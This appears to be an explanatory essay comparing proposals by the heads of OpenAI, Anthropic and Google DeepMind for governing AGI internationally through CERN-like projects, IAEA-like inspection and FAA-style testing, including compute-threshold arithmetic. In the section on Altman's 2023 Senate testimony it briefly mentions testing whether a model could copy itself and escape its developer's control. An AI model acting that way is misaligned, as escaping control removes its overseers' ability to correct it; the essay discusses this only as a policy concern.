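# How the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would govern AGI internationally

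## The three leaders and the institutions they compare AI to

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis leads DeepMind, which he co-founded and which is now Google's main AI laboratory. All three companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The three leaders expect AGI soon and have argued publicly that it calls for international rules. Since 2023 they have variously proposed a joint scientific project, an international inspectorate, a coalition of democracies, closer work with the US national-security agencies, a US-led body that tests models, and an agreed limit on the pace of development. Several of these ideas borrow from existing institutions, including a physics laboratory, a nuclear inspectorate, an aviation regulator and a body that polices stockbrokers.

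### The leaders and their posts

Altman helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015. He remains its chief executive, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on a statement that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026.

Amodei worked at OpenAI and then, in 2021, co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research, and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He is still Anthropic's chief executive (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

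Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and led it for twelve years after Google bought it in 2014. He was still signing as chief executive in July 2026, but stepped down on 5 August, as Nolan (2026) reported that day in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over running it as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Google's *Featured authors* page lists both men under their new titles. Press reports were calling Hassabis the chair by September, and in November some described Kavukcuoglu as the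 lab's chief, which is a fair description of his job, though Google has not given him the title of chief executive.

Pichai said the reshuffle would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Nolan reports that it followed delays to models and a string of senior departures, which is compatible with Pichai's account. Hassabis now has more time to argue for a governance policy but less direct power to make his company follow it, while Altman and Amodei can still commit their companies to a policy. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names Pichai as the Google executive at President Trump's White House meeting with AI executives on 29 September 2026.

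The leaders also have a great deal of money at stake in these rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Strict rules might slow these companies down, or they might burden smaller rivals more. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning seeking rules that serve the firm they are supposed to restrain.

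### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

There is no agreed test for AGI, and the leaders define it a little differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hassabis usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought it likely to arrive if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more computing power, held for only another year or two. A treaty obligation that began "at AGI" could therefore begin on three different dates, depending on which definition was used.

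Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Developers' definitions vary, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. US officials now use it for much weaker AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. So the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the same day, covers ordinary AI despite its name. When Altman proposes limits on superintelligence, he is using the word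 in its older, stronger sense.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Regulations usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them or by their test results. Computing power is easy to measure and developers know it in advance, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods become more efficient. Test results are more closely related to what people worry about, but they depend on good tests and are available later. Amodei's June proposal uses a computing threshold to decide which models must undergo testing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement by Altman and Brockman, is about how capable AI becomes relative to people, which can't be determined from computing power.

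Two more terms became central in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He considers this the main reason progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. The second term, "pacing", is his proposed response. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. He distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

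### What the four institutions do

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that belongs to its member states. European governments founded it in 1954 to pool money for particle physics on a scale none could afford alone. According to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, member states fund CERN and govern it through a council. Each state sends one delegate to represent its government and one to represent national science, but has a single vote, and a simple majority decides. The states' contributions pay for equipment such as the Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. Under its founding convention, CERN does no work for military requirements and must make its results generally available.

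CERN is a research laboratory. It has never been a regulator and has no authority over physicists who work elsewhere. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want an international laboratory that builds advanced systems. Others want one that only studies safety, but Chatham House points out that such a laboratory would probably not control the most capable models and would depend on companies for information about them.

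The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, has authority to check what states do with nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure the material, seal containers and review footage from on-site cameras. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material or activities. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board of governors reports it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot force a state to comply, so the Council decides on any sanctions.

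The IAEA does not license reactors either. A company that wants to run one in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and other countries have their own regulators. The IAEA publishes safety standards that these regulators can adopt. The phrase "IAEA-like licensing", which is common in discussions of AI, combines international inspection of what states have declared with national permission to operate. An international agency that could forbid a company from training or releasing a model would have a power the IAEA has never had over reactors.

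Aircraft need approval before they enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a US government agency, certifies a new design only after the manufacturer has shown, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that it meets the safety rules. The FAA also certifies the production line and each finished aeroplane. It can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. The FAA authorises the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, and official inquiries into the crashes criticised how this arrangement had worked.

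In his June essay, Amodei compared AI regulation to the FAA's regulation of aircraft. He argued that frontier models should pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of one that fails. He thought the most powerful systems might before long look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and might then need stricter rules. He left open whether a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government should do the testing.

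Finance already has something close to the private version. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry-funded non-profit that polices brokers in the United States. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets qualifying exams, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A similar body for AI could pay specialists more than a civil service can, and might revise its tests faster. It would also take its income from the companies it was judging, so how well it worked would depend a good deal on how closely the government supervised it. FINRA is one of the precedents for a US standards body, which came under discussion in the summer of 2026, that would set and run tests for frontier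 models.

### Who builds, and who is inside

These models differ in who would build AGI. In a joint project like CERN, several states or companies would share one development effort. Models based on inspection, certification or industry regulation would leave development to whoever is already doing it, currently a handful of private companies, and add a check at some point in the process.

The institutions also differ in which states can take part. CERN's members choose whom to admit and can withdraw the privilege. Its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA is useful only because rivals belong to it, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both members from the start. The FAA and FINRA are American bodies with no foreign members, although other countries' regulators often rely on the FAA's certificates. China is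 the hard case for AI because, as Chatham House observes, most of the leading laboratories are either there or in the United States. A plan that works without China needs to account for what happens if China builds AGI anyway, while one that depends on China needs a reason for Beijing to join and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word.

### The leaders' main statements, 2023 to 2026

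Each of the three leaders has backed more than one approach. Altman asked for an international inspectorate in 2023, a US-led coalition in 2024, and limits agreed among the laboratories in 2026. Hassabis has included bodies modelled on both CERN and the IAEA in one proposal. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China, but also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with it. Some of these positions are compatible, since a joint project could also have inspectors. Others are harder to reconcile, such as denying a country advanced chips while asking it to open its data centres. Labels such as "Altman's IAEA" or "Amodei's coalition" are therefore shorthand for positions the leaders took at particular times, often alongside others.

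- 16 May 2023: Altman tells a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models.
- 22 May 2023: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggest something like an IAEA for superintelligence.
- 30 May 2023: All three leaders sign a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- July 2023: Amodei asks the Senate for a secure chip supply chain and a testing regime for powerful models.
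- October 2023: Hassabis proposes a body like the UN's climate-science panel first, with equivalents of CERN and the IAEA to follow.
- July 2024: Altman, in the *Washington Post*, calls for a US-led coalition to keep AI in democratic hands.
- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes an "entente" of democracies.
- February 2025: Hassabis calls for a "CERN for AGI", together with an inspectorate and a UN-like body above both.
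- 10 March 2025: Amodei discusses US leadership in AI at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).
- January 2026: Hassabis says at Davos that a somewhat slower pace would be better, but would take coordination.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, dated by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*; it opposes helping China's AI industry, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
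- February 2026: Altman tells a summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA for AI.
- June 2026: Amodei proposes mandatory testing on the model of the FAA.
- Summer 2026: Altman publishes a detailed framework for regulating AI, following an executive order from Trump.
- July 2026: Hassabis, still signing as chief executive, backs a US-led standards body.
- August 2026: Hassabis tells staff that he is giving up daily management to work on the larger questions about AGI.
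- September 2026: Amodei sets out three steps for pacing: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, then global coordination.
- 29 September 2026: Amodei signs the White House accord for Anthropic and, as Basu reports, calls it only "a start".
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman ask laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports.
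- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes five principles for US legislation, among them speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

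## Joint development: Hassabis's CERN for the last steps to AGI

Demis Hassabis would like the companies and countries racing to build AGI to stop competing shortly before any of them succeeds and finish the work together. He told Emily Chang of Bloomberg at Davos in January 2026 that this had always been his dream. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which he describes an international equivalent of CERN where "all the best minds in the world would collaborate together" on the final steps. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would join the engineers, because the project would also have to work out what people want from AGI and how to use it for everyone's benefit.

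In a 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said scientists in the joint effort would make sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. He thought this might take a decade or even two longer. People could still benefit from AI in the meantime, because researchers could build narrow systems like AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and use them to look for cures, materials and sources of energy.

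Unlike CERN's member states, none of which could have afforded its machines alone, several AI companies can afford to pursue AGI by themselves, and each hopes to profit from getting there first. Hassabis wants them to pool the work for safety, which means persuading them to give up an advantage.

### From safety research to building AGI

Hassabis first proposed a more modest CERN that would study how to make AI safe. He didn't say that it would build AGI. In October 2023, a week before the governments' AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he told The Guardian that oversight could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). Eventually he wanted "a Cern for AI safety" that would do research internationally, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to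 audit AI systems. He added that none of these analogies was directly applicable and that AGI was still a long way off.

At the 2024 TED conference, its head, Chris Anderson, asked Hassabis what would prevent a company that had fallen behind from trying to catch up over a weekend by gambling on an AI that rewrote its own code. Hassabis replied that laboratories would need to collaborate more as AGI came closer, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said he wasn't yet worried about the competition, because the technology was young and the leading scientists knew one another well. Later that year, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of work toward AGI.

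Hassabis's fullest version of the proposal, from February 2025, has three parts. A "CERN for AGI" would be an international research collaboration at the frontier, aimed at making AGI as safe as possible. An inspectorate like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects and deal with them. Above both, a body resembling the UN would give many countries a say in how to use and deploy the resulting systems. The inspectorate is essential because a joint project can't end a race if one of its members, or a state that never joined, is secretly running a rival project, whereas CERN has never needed one because a second particle accelerator does no harm.

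That same month, at the AI summit in Paris, Hassabis said that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific recipe for achieving this cooperation. In April, when asked what kept him up at night, he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that it was the lack of international standards and cooperation. He meant cooperation between companies and researchers as well as between countries.

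### The Davos answer on a pause

At Davos, Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," Hassabis said, and went on to describe his idea of a CERN for AGI. Stellar Moments dates the interview to 20 January 2026.

Hassabis then added a condition that some of the enthusiastic responses left out. He said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. Chang had asked only about companies, but his answer included states too. He was willing to stop if everybody else stopped, but did not offer to slow Google down first.

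The writer Robert Wright remarked in his newsletter that AI safety advocates had applauded Hassabis online for a promise that was easy to make, since nobody expects all his competitors to agree soon. Wright is right, but the promise is still informative, because a chief executive who thought the present pace was good for the world would have had no reason to say yes. In the same week, Hassabis told a Davos panel that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, and Amodei, on the same panel, said that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* summed up the week as one in which the people racing to build AGI said that slowing down would probably be better for everyone.

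The answer was also consistent with Hassabis's view in 2023, when he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He has since said the pause would not have helped, because only the signatories would have stopped and it was unclear who would have monitored it. He thought a long pause might even have made things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, and by the end a talented programmer might have as much computing power at home as a data centre has now.

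That argument creates a problem for his own plan. If the joint project takes ten or twenty years longer than the race would, computing power will keep getting cheaper, and more outsiders will be able to attempt AGI on their own. The inspectorate would have more sites to watch every year, unless states also controlled who could buy chips. So a slow, careful CERN depends heavily on the other institutions in the 2025 version, which Hassabis did not mention in the Davos answer.

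### The case for finishing together

The best argument for the plan is that it could make the first AGI safer. Hassabis told the TED audience that there are probably many ways to build AGI safely, and almost certainly some that are unsafe. He said humanity has to get through a bottleneck in which the first AGI systems need safe architectures, ideally with mathematical guarantees about what they do, or at least practical ones. After that, many different systems could branch off from the safe designs. In a race, a company choosing between two designs has a strong reason to pick the one that will be ready sooner. A joint project could choose the safer one even if it took years longer, provided that nobody outside the project was about to finish.

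A joint project would also let researchers share what they know about safety. On the Davos panel, Hassabis said he was sure the technical risks could be solved if the best minds had the time and focus to collaborate on them. He thought it would be much harder to make the systems safe if separate projects were racing each other. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Scientists in a single project could check one another's work in full.

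The plan's value depends on how hard the problem is. Hassabis called it "very tractable" at Davos, but nine months earlier he had told Perrigo that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk and that very smart people disagreed about it. If the problem is tractable, extra time might be enough to solve it. The plan may be even more valuable if he is wrong, since scientists who discovered that they couldn't control a system could stop much more easily if they had no competitors.

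Hassabis told Axios in Paris that AI was too important for only one set of people to work on, and that those affected by it should have a say in how it is deployed. At present a few companies make most of these decisions, and their boards answer to investors. An international body could claim to act for many more people, but employing philosophers and economists would not by itself make its laboratory legitimate. Most of the legitimacy would have to come from the UN-like body above the laboratory, and Hassabis has said very little about how that body would vote or whom it would represent.

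Hassabis has also acknowledged that the race has benefits. He told Abram that competition speeds up progress, and that the public gets to use technology perhaps only three to six months behind what the laboratories have. He thought it was probably better for society to meet AI in small steps than to have AGI arrive all at once. He also said developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them, however good the company's internal testing is. This last point is a serious objection to a closed project, because the plan's whole purpose is safety. The project could release intermediate versions to the public, as companies do now, but Hassabis hasn't said that it would.

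### Three projects called a "CERN for AI"

Hassabis himself has used the comparison with CERN for two quite different institutions, and some Europeans use it for a third.

One is a project that builds AGI, which is what Hassabis described in 2025 and 2026. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gives a more detailed version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He proposes a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and grows steadily. Its members would design and build highly secure chips and data centres together, collaborate on safety research, and agree on a plan for taking AI well beyond human intelligence. Brundage offers this as one reasonably specific scenario to encourage discussion, and doesn't try to defend it fully.

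Another is a laboratory that does only safety research, which Hassabis wanted in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, including Brundage, had set out a similar idea. It described four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would help more countries get access to advanced AI. An AI Safety Project, the one that resembles CERN, would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. Three of these correspond closely to bodies that Hassabis listed three months later: the commission to the climate panel, the safety project to the "Cern for AI safety", and the governance organisation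 to the auditor.

Ho and his co-authors saw two main obstacles to the safety project. It would depend on companies for access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most capable ones, where their work may matter most. Still, companies could contribute to a safety laboratory and go on competing, so it would be much easier to set up than a joint AGI project but wouldn't end the race.

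The European proposal aims instead to give the European Union a say in how AI develops. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argued for a CERN for AI in a 2024 report and published a blueprint for the institution in 2025. Europe has good researchers but much less computing power than the United States, and its companies have fallen behind in general-purpose AI. The think tank wants European governments to pool public money to build trustworthy general-purpose systems, which it estimated would cost roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also used the name in February 2025, when she described a public-private partnership for very large computing centres as akin to a CERN for AI.

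A European laboratory of this kind could do excellent work on safety, and it would make Europe less dependent on American companies. However, it would add another developer to the race that Hassabis wants to end. Support for the European plan is therefore weak evidence that governments would support his.

### What Hassabis leaves open

Hassabis has never published a design for the project, and the questions he hasn't answered include several that would decide whether anyone joined.

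It isn't clear what would trigger the merger. Hassabis speaks of "the final steps", and told Abram that the latter stages of building AGI were already under way. By that account the time for the CERN has come, though in 2024 he thought competition was probably still fine. His test for AGI, as he described it to Perrigo, is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. That test can't serve as the trigger, because a system that passed would already be AGI and the merger has to happen earlier. OpenAI's 2018 charter was more definite. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone would still have to estimate those odds, and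 a high estimate would hurt the leading company most and help its rivals most.

Hassabis also has not said who would pay for the project or where it would be. CERN runs on a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. In 2024, when Anderson mentioned reports of a $100 billion computer for OpenAI, Hassabis said he thought Google would invest more than that over time. Governments could in principle find such sums, but using companies' existing data centres would be much quicker. Many of those are in the United States, where the American government would have power over the buildings and the electricity supply, whatever the project's charter said about international control. A new site in a neutral country would avoid this problem but take years to build.

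Hassabis's proposal also leaves open who would own the finished model. CERN has a duty to share its results, which is sensible for measurements of particles, but Hassabis has warned that making powerful AI openly available makes it harder to keep from people who would use it for harm. The project would therefore presumably have to guard the finished model. Someone would need to hold its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and someone would need to decide who could use it and who received the income. The UN-like body might make these decisions, but Hassabis has described its role only in general terms.

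The companies would want to know whether they could lend researchers to the project and go on selling their existing models, or would have to give up frontier development altogether. Shareholders who had funded the race would expect compensation if it was called off. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI laboratory in August 2026, and even when he ran it he could not have committed Google to any of this on his own authority.

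Finally, Hassabis hasn't said whether China would be a member. Much of what he says suggests it should be, since he wants the best minds in the world and thinks a pause is useless without worldwide agreement. But he also told Perrigo that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted any more, and that Google DeepMind's work on cyber defence and biosecurity was very important for the West. A project with Chinese members would need to share its most sensitive research with a government that its American members regard as an adversary. If China were excluded, the project would be a Western one with a Chinese competitor, and would have much less freedom to go slowly.

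Brundage's version avoids some of these problems by starting early and small. Its members don't need to recognise the last moment before AGI, because they begin with secure hardware and safety research and add partners over time. They can also learn whether they can trust one another before anything decisive is at stake, whereas under Hassabis's plan rivals would begin their closest cooperation when they had the most to gain by breaking away.

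### An ideal world

Hassabis has been open about how unlikely the plan is. In Paris in February 2025, he compared it with climate policy, where he saw less cooperation than before, and said this didn't bode well. According to AFP's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025), 58 countries, including China, had just called for closer coordination on governing AI at a summit there, but the United States and Britain had refused to sign. Hassabis said in London that June that any meaningful arrangement had to be international, and that this looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". At Davos the next January, he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

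On the panel with Amodei, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, brought up a CERN-like organisation, only to say that it was a million years from the real world. Amodei replied that Anthropic was only one company and had to work in the environment that existed. Hassabis takes much the same view of his own position. He told Abram that in his ideal world the best scientists would be working together on AGI, but added, "We're not in that world". He blamed commercial pressure, which he called ferocious, and the rivalry between the United States and China. He regretted this as a scientist, but said he was also a pragmatic engineer who had to deal with the world as he found it.

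His influence has shrunk as well. When DeepMind started in 2010, it had few serious competitors, and its founders could imagine still being ahead when AGI came close. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that DeepMind was now "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He promised to try anyway. In the same discussion, Sebastian Mallaby, who has interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoken to about 100 people around him, was asked whether the world could trust Hassabis with such a task. The answer matters less than it would have ten years ago, because even a wholly trustworthy Hassabis can't make the others join.

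Hassabis falls back on cooperation among the people who run the laboratories. He told Chang that he was on good terms with nearly all of them, and mentioned close work with Anthropic on safety and security. Such contacts can spread good practice quickly, but they don't bind anyone, and they depend on a few individuals staying in their jobs and on good terms. In June 2026 he was still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and he called for regulation nimble enough to keep up with the technology.

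He has also argued for minimum safety standards that every country would apply before companies deployed a model. This is a much smaller step than a joint project, since states could agree on standards without sharing a laboratory or deciding who owns AGI. His July 2026 plan goes in this direction. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown, while companies kept building them separately.

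## International inspection: Altman's IAEA for superintelligence

Sam Altman has mostly wanted companies to keep building advanced AI separately, under an international inspectorate. He called for outside control twice within a week in May 2023, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on the 16th and in a short post on OpenAI's website, written with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, on the 22nd. The inspectorate is the central institution in Altman's proposal, whereas Hassabis wants one largely to protect his joint project from rivals working in secret.

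### A licence to build

The Senate hearing took place less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman suggested that the United States might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a certain capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). When a senator asked which reforms he would make, he first proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules*, the agency would license the creation of large models, which would then have to pass tests before release. The government could therefore stop a dangerous project before training began or keep the model from reaching the public.

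Altman proposed "a U.S. or global agency", in the words of The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He admitted to the senators that a global agency sounded impractical, but he cited the IAEA as a precedent. He also thought that American influence over the supply of advanced chips could help the United States set standards that other countries would accept. Congress never created the licensing agency.

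### The post of May 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They offered initial thoughts on coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and the research needed to make such systems safe.

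OpenAI's leaders described two ways to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many of the current efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. The government project is close to Hassabis's joint project, and OpenAI's leaders suggested it five months before he first spoke publicly of a "Cern for AI safety" and almost two years before his "CERN for AGI". Altman and Hassabis have each suggested both an IAEA-like body and a CERN-like project, so it is misleading to credit each man with only one of them. Their versions of the joint project still differ, because Hassabis talks about scientists coming together for the last steps before AGI, whereas OpenAI's leaders expected governments to create the project and did not reserve it for that stage.

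A yearly limit would be much easier for the companies to accept because they could stay separate and keep selling their products. However, it would require an agreed measure of capability, and Altman and his co-authors did not suggest one. Altman and Brockman returned to capability limits in November 2026.

The authority they wanted would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely developers could deploy a model, and set how securely they had to guard it. The IAEA inspects and audits but cannot impose such restrictions, so "something like an IAEA" understates the proposal, which would give an international body some of the powers that the FAA has over aircraft.

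Altman and his co-authors proposed introducing international inspection in stages. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of what the agency might later require, and individual countries could then make those requirements law. Nobody would have to wait for a treaty, and inspectors would start with rules that developers had already tried. But the first companies and countries to adopt the rules would take on burdens that their rivals wouldn't. At Davos, Hassabis made the same complaint about partial pauses.

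The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. That seems sensible, because the United States and China could both want to prevent a catastrophe while agreeing on almost nothing about speech. The proposal would also let companies and open-source projects build models below the threshold without licences or audits. This partly answers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to keep small competitors out, although a firm hoping to catch up with OpenAI would still have to cross the threshold.

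They called safety an open research question, and inspectors can certify that a superintelligence is safe only if somebody knows how to tell. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem, co-led by Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Altman and his co-authors also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically what limits AI systems operate within, but that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

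### What inspectors could count

The authors had some hope that their plan was practical because inspectors could track computing power and energy. A worked example shows what this would involve. Suppose the rules cover any model whose training takes 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is roughly what a developer might get in practice from an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs:

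10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site would then need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use. Inspectors could look for buildings with an electricity supply that large, compare the chips inside with the manufacturers' sales records, and check the developer's logs against the electricity meter.

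Inspectors would have to count chip-days as well as chips. A developer with 8,000 chips could finish the same training run in a year, and one with 29,000 chips could spread them over several sites. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for, because a company can use the same hardware to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Logs would help, but they contain commercial secrets, and a government might fear that foreign inspectors would pass those secrets on.

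A more serious problem is that a fixed threshold weakens as training methods become more efficient. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, after three years a developer could match the original model with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. About 1,100 of the same chips could do that in 100 days, and newer chips would reduce the number further. The model would be just as dangerous as the one the rules were written for, but far below the threshold.

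The agency could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but it would then have to inspect more and more companies, most of them doing nothing alarming. OpenAI's leaders wanted to spare ordinary developers that burden. If the agency left the threshold alone, it would still catch the newest and largest models, since the leading companies keep increasing the size of their training runs. A fixed threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find whoever is at the frontier, but a poor way to find everyone who has a model of a given capability.

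Altman told the senators that he would rather set thresholds by capability, according to The Washington Times. Such thresholds would still cover dangerous models as training gets cheaper. But inspectors can't test a model's capabilities before it exists, and somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on this, Altman was reluctant to answer, but then suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. An inspectorate would probably need both kinds of threshold, using computing power to decide whom to visit and capability tests to decide what restrictions to impose.

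The falling cost of AI also creates a tension within the 2023 post. The post argues that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence, partly because building it gets cheaper every year and more groups are trying. It says that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Inspecting a few very large projects takes much less surveillance than enforcing a ban. But if smaller and smaller projects can reach the same capability, inspectors will eventually have to watch almost as many people as they would under a ban. The proposal makes most sense as a way to control the first superintelligent systems and gain some years to prepare for cheaper ones.

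### Chips, uranium and copied models

The comparison with nuclear material works quite well for the hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, just as only a few countries can enrich uranium on a large scale, and both require expensive equipment that is hard to hide. An inspector who starts at the factory can follow the chips to their buyers. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, the technical obstacles to inspecting a willing developer are manageable.

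The amount of material that matters is much more stable in the nuclear case. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough to make a bomb. Physics largely determines that figure, so it won't drop sharply from one year to the next.

Trained models are also much easier than uranium to steal without leaving a gap. A careful audit can reveal that uranium is missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. The copy may fit on a few hard drives, and running it takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Altman and his co-authors wanted the international authority to impose levels of security, which would help to prevent theft. But an inspector who discovered a theft afterwards would have no way to retrieve every copy, and the same would be true if a developer had deliberately published its model.

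The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and they choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. The IAEA has much stronger rights in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to concentrate on the United States and China, which lead the field, and neither is used to giving foreign inspectors the access that the IAEA has in those other countries.

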